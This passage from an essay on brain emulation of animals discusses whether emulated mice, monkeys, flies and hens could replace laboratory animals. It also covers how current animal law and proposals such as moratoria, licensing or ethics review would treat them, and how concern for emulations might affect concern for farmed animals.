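An emulated mouse could replace a living one in a laboratory, whereas one in a simulated meadow would simply be an additional animal. British laboratories carried out 2.64 million procedures on protected animals in 2024, according to the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025). Just under half of these were to create or breed genetically altered animals, and the rest were experiments. The nervous system was the largest field of basic research, with 170,880 procedures, or 12% of all experiments. An emulated brain would be most useful in this field, and every experiment it replaced would also reduce the need to breed animals.

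### What governments plan to use instead

The UK strategy aims to end animal experiments "in all but exceptional circumstances" and sets dates for the tests that are easiest to replace. Under the strategy, regulators should rely only on non-animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and for the strength of botulinum toxin by the end of 2027. The traditional toxin test uses up to 100 mice to find the dose that kills half of them. Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn* reports that the government also wants to cut the use of dogs and primates in testing human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary.

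The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, announced a similar shift in April 2025. Since July 2025, it has issued no calls for research that uses only animals, though scientists can still propose such research themselves (UCSF's *NIH Funding Announcements to Align with NIH Initiative to Prioritize Human-based Research*). In June 2026, it opened an office to develop and test alternatives (NIH, 2026).

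The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, issued a rule on 21 September 2026 that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout its regulations. The FDA (2026) said the change clarifies that companies may use other methods where appropriate, and the rule does not ban any animal study. The new definition explicitly includes computer modelling, and the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the agency withdraws it because of serious objections (National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026)).

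Computer models already play a large part in these plans. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that 49% of the alternative methods that drug developers submitted over 15 years were computer-based. One example in the UK strategy is a model from Oxford University and the drug company Janssen. The researchers tested 62 drugs and reference compounds on 1,213 simulated human heart cells and predicted dangerous heart rhythms with 89% accuracy, compared with at most 75% in earlier animal studies. Another is a statistical program that uses data on more than 400 chemicals to estimate how likely a substance is to cause a skin allergy.

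Neither model contains a nervous system, so neither raises any question about suffering. They work because each is used to answer one narrow question. Regulators have validated alternatives to animal tests for skin allergies, but not for harm to a developing foetus or the effects of taking a drug for years. The UK strategy says that alternatives cannot yet model a whole organism.

An emulated animal might fill that gap, but official plans mostly focus on models of people. NIH (2025) describes computational models that simulate human systems, and the European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) points to "virtual human twins". This focus makes sense because a drug can affect animals and people differently. In 2006, six volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412 that had caused no visible harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned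 human dose. All six had life-threatening immune reactions. The drug's target works differently in monkeys and humans, so even a perfect emulation of a monkey's body would have given the same false reassurance.

Price is another obstacle. The FDA puts the cost of a laboratory monkey at up to $50,000. Drug companies mostly use macaques, which have roughly 3 to 6 billion neurons. Scaling the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour for a human brain by neuron count gives about $1,400 to $2,800 an hour for a macaque's. A six-month study would cost $6 million to $12 million per emulated monkey, and the emulation would have no liver or kidneys for the drug to damage. For antibody drugs, the FDA expects to spare hundreds of primates a year simply by accepting three-month studies where it used to expect six-month ones.

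The case for emulation is stronger when the animal is not standing in for a human. A neuroscientist who wants to know how a mouse remembers a maze needs a mouse's brain, and a vet testing a sedative for dogs needs a dog's. The Commission's roadmap does not cover testing veterinary medicines in the species they are meant for, and emulations may eventually be able to fill that gap.

### The ideal laboratory animal might suffer

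In the talk that IEET summarised, Sandberg suggested that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal might also be too painful to do on an emulated one. A more faithful emulation can better replace the animal, but it is also more likely to suffer. Mistreating a crude model that doesn't respond to stress is probably harmless, but such a model is useless for studying stress. A model that loses its appetite, sleeps badly and recovers on antidepressants would be extremely useful, but the same signs would be worrying in a living mouse.

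The dilemma is less serious for some research. Someone studying how the eye detects movement may need to emulate only the retina and part of the visual system, which probably can't suffer on their own, but someone testing a painkiller may need every part of the brain that makes pain unpleasant. If pain requires living tissue, even the best emulation would feel no pain and there would be no dilemma, though the laboratory couldn't confirm this.

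Replacing living mice could also increase expected suffering if emulations are cheap. At the earlier figure of a 24.5% chance that an emulated mouse is sentient, replacing one living mouse with one emulation cuts expected suffering by about three-quarters, but replacing it with 100 makes expected suffering nearly 25 times as great. The break-even point at that figure is about four emulations per living mouse, though it is probably somewhat higher because living laboratory mice also suffer from confinement and handling. A laboratory could easily exceed it, since being able to copy a mouse for free gives it an incentive to test 100 doses instead of three.

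Developers would also probably make many faulty versions before a good one. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and then builds a human emulation called Emma. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, and for much of that time her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis. A mouse emulation might go through something similar. Researchers would also need living animals, because building the model requires recording from brains and cutting them up. Emulation would therefore increase the number of animals in laboratories at first.

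### Whom animal law protects

The European Union's Directive 2010/63, which governs animal experiments, applies to "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", such as octopuses and squid. It covers larvae once they can feed independently and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. An emulated mouse or zebrafish larva is not a live animal in any ordinary sense, so the directive does not limit what a laboratory can do to it.

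The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod, or any decapod crustacean, such as a crab. These are biological groups, so a computer program doesn't belong to any of them. Ministers can add other invertebrates without a new Act, but not software. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals. It doesn't prohibit cruelty, so it would do little to protect an emulated mouse even if it covered one.

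The law could even push laboratories towards emulations. The directive, as quoted by the Commission, defines replacement as a method "not entailing the use of live animals", so an emulated mouse would count as a complete replacement however much it suffered. British law allows an experiment on a protected animal only when no alternative is available, so a laboratory might have to use an emulated mouse once it had passed validation. Lawmakers wrote these rules when the alternatives were cell cultures and statistics, and had no reason to ask whether a replacement could suffer.

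Existing law offers some models for protecting emulations. The European Union's directive on animal research covers cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain, and the same reason could apply to an emulation if the evidence were good enough. The directive still applies when an anaesthetic removes all of an animal's pain, so a similar law for emulations would not let a laboratory avoid review by using virtual painkillers. It also covers procedures on embryos that would otherwise be too young to qualify, if the laboratory will let them develop further and they are likely to suffer later as a result. Altering a stored snapshot of an emulation is similar, because any suffering would begin only when someone ran it.

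Some American states have passed laws that limit the legal standing of software. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred public bodies from recognising artificial intelligence, inanimate objects or nonhuman animals as legal persons. Utah's law seems to cover an emulated dog whichever of these categories a court puts it in. But this need not prevent the state from protecting it, since living dogs are not legal persons in Utah either, and cruelty to them is still a crime. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further and proposed declaring AI systems nonsentient. If a law like that covered emulations, it would be much more harmful to them, because the case for protecting them depends on whether they are sentient, and legislators would have settled that by vote.

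### A moratorium, precautions or case-by-case review

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the strictest of the main proposals, a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Scientists would use the time to work out the risks, and governments could then lift the ban early, extend it or make it more precise. Building a mouse emulation with a 24.5% chance of being sentient would clearly be a known risk, so the ban would prohibit it.

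The moratorium would harm some living animals. If emulations could otherwise replace a tenth of Britain's procedures on the nervous system from 2040 to 2050, the moratorium would lead to about 170,000 more procedures on living animals, and a living mouse is almost certainly sentient. But it would also prevent the creation of faulty emulations. Whether it would do more good than harm depends mostly on how many emulations it would have taken to replace each animal.

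*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) cites Metzinger's work in recommending that nobody intentionally build conscious AI. This rule is narrower than Metzinger's, since a laboratory that emulates a mouse to study epilepsy doesn't intend to create a conscious being, even if it knows it might. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay systems that merit moral consideration until they have resolved the ethical problems. Their condition could be harder to meet than Metzinger's date, because people may never agree that the problems are solved.

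In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should judge which ones are. He also proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates or run even a small risk of creating them, on condition that they follow a code of practice and are open about their work. Because technology can move faster than governments, he thinks regulation should cover plausible future developments as well as current ones.

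Fernandez and colleagues write that the effects of a new technology are hard to predict while it is still easy to control, and that by the time they are clear, it may be too late to change course. Birch's approach is meant to solve this problem. Bradley and Saad add that brain emulations are a good subject for early rules because nobody makes money from them yet. A company that had already sold a million emulated pets would have a strong financial reason to doubt that the pets could suffer. The main drawback of acting early is that some rules will turn out to be wrong or unnecessary.

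A third option is to review experiments on emulations as ethics committees already review experiments on animals. A committee would ask whether the laboratory could answer its question with a simpler model or fewer runs, and whether it could remove more of the pain. A review that took 40 hours of experts' time at $100 an hour would cost $4,000. That is about as much as running an emulated mouse for 90 hours, and trivial for a project that may cost $1 billion.

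Committees may not understand emulations well enough to judge them, though. The UK strategy cites a 2023 review, the Rawle Report, which found that reviewers often knew too little about the alternatives to animal experiments. They would know even less about whether a particular program could suffer. Chomanski's doubts about whether research ethics boards protect anyone also apply here. Still, if a laboratory already has such a committee, it seems the best place to start, because the same people could compare the emulated mice with the living mice they would replace.

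All three proposals are harder to apply to hobbyists who run fly models at home. Metzinger's ban would require them to stop if running a model with about a 1% chance of feeling anything counts as knowingly risking consciousness. But the fly's connectome is public and the program fits on a laptop, so enforcing the ban would mean searching people's computers.

Birch counts living adult flies as sentience candidates, but the models in the fly games don't reproduce enough of a fly's behaviour to qualify. Licensing every hobbyist would be disproportionate to such a small risk. Running ahead of the technology might instead mean agreeing now on what to do when a much better fly model appears. For example, the few institutions that can map a brain could publish their best models with conditions, such as a ban on stimulating the pain pathways for entertainment. Some users would ignore the conditions,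 but setting them would take almost no money or effort.

An ethics committee would probably never hear about the hobbyist, who has no institution and isn't doing research. A $4,000 review would also cost as much as running the fly continuously for at least eleven years, even at four cents an hour. And it would be strange to make people get permission to simulate a fly when they can legally swat one without it.

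### What the public thinks

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked adults in the United States for their views on AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Some questions cover digital copies of animals, but the main figures are for sentient AI in general. In 2023, about one in five people thought that some AI systems were already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% a ban on developing it. Bradley and Saad cite a finding from the same project that younger people were more concerned about language models suffering.

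So a moratorium like Metzinger's might be popular, but not necessarily for his reasons. People can support a ban on sentient AI because it might suffer or because it might be dangerous, and few would consider an emulated mouse dangerous. Surveys are also a poor guide to what people will give up. In a 2017 survey by the same institute, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though nearly all Americans eat meat. Support for the rights of emulated animals might prove just as weak if those rights raised the price of a game or a medicine.

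### Competition with farmed animals for concern

People who work to protect living animals may worry that emulations will take attention, money and campaigners' time away from that work. Britain slaughters about a billion chickens a year, roughly 400 times the number of animal procedures in its laboratories, while no emulated animal yet exists. Fernandez and colleagues warn that if society wrongly treats AI systems as conscious, it may neglect beings that are, including animals.

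Kindness to emulated animals could also be an easy way for people to feel virtuous, which might make them do less for living ones. Giving an emulated hen more space may cost almost nothing, while giving a living hen more space takes money and land. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of whether people behave worse after doing something good. They found a modest effect, but it was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller. Nobody has tested whether kindness to a virtual animal makes people less kind to a living one.

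Concern for emulations might instead widen concern for animals in general. Anyone who thinks an emulated mouse matters because it may feel pain has already accepted a reason to care about chickens, whose capacity for pain is much less doubtful. There is some precedent for concern spreading from one group to another. Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. In 1874 he helped rescue an abused girl in New York, and then helped found a society to protect children. But many people love their dogs and don't think about pigs, and Bergh's case shows only that concern for animals and concern for children can support each other.

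So few people work on emulated animals that this work probably diverts little money from living animals for now. There is a good case for keeping it that way, because money spent on hens helps animals that exist and almost certainly suffer. Emulations should get only the modest amount needed to draft rules before an industry develops. That balance would change if companies began running large numbers of convincing mouse emulations.

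Emulations might also help farmed animals directly. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, three times as many as a mouse, so on the earlier estimates an emulated hen would cost around $140 an hour today. For $140,000, researchers could observe one for 1,000 hours in different kinds of housing and learn which distressed her most. This might improve the lives of billions of living hens, but researchers would have to put the emulated hen in the worst housing to identify it.
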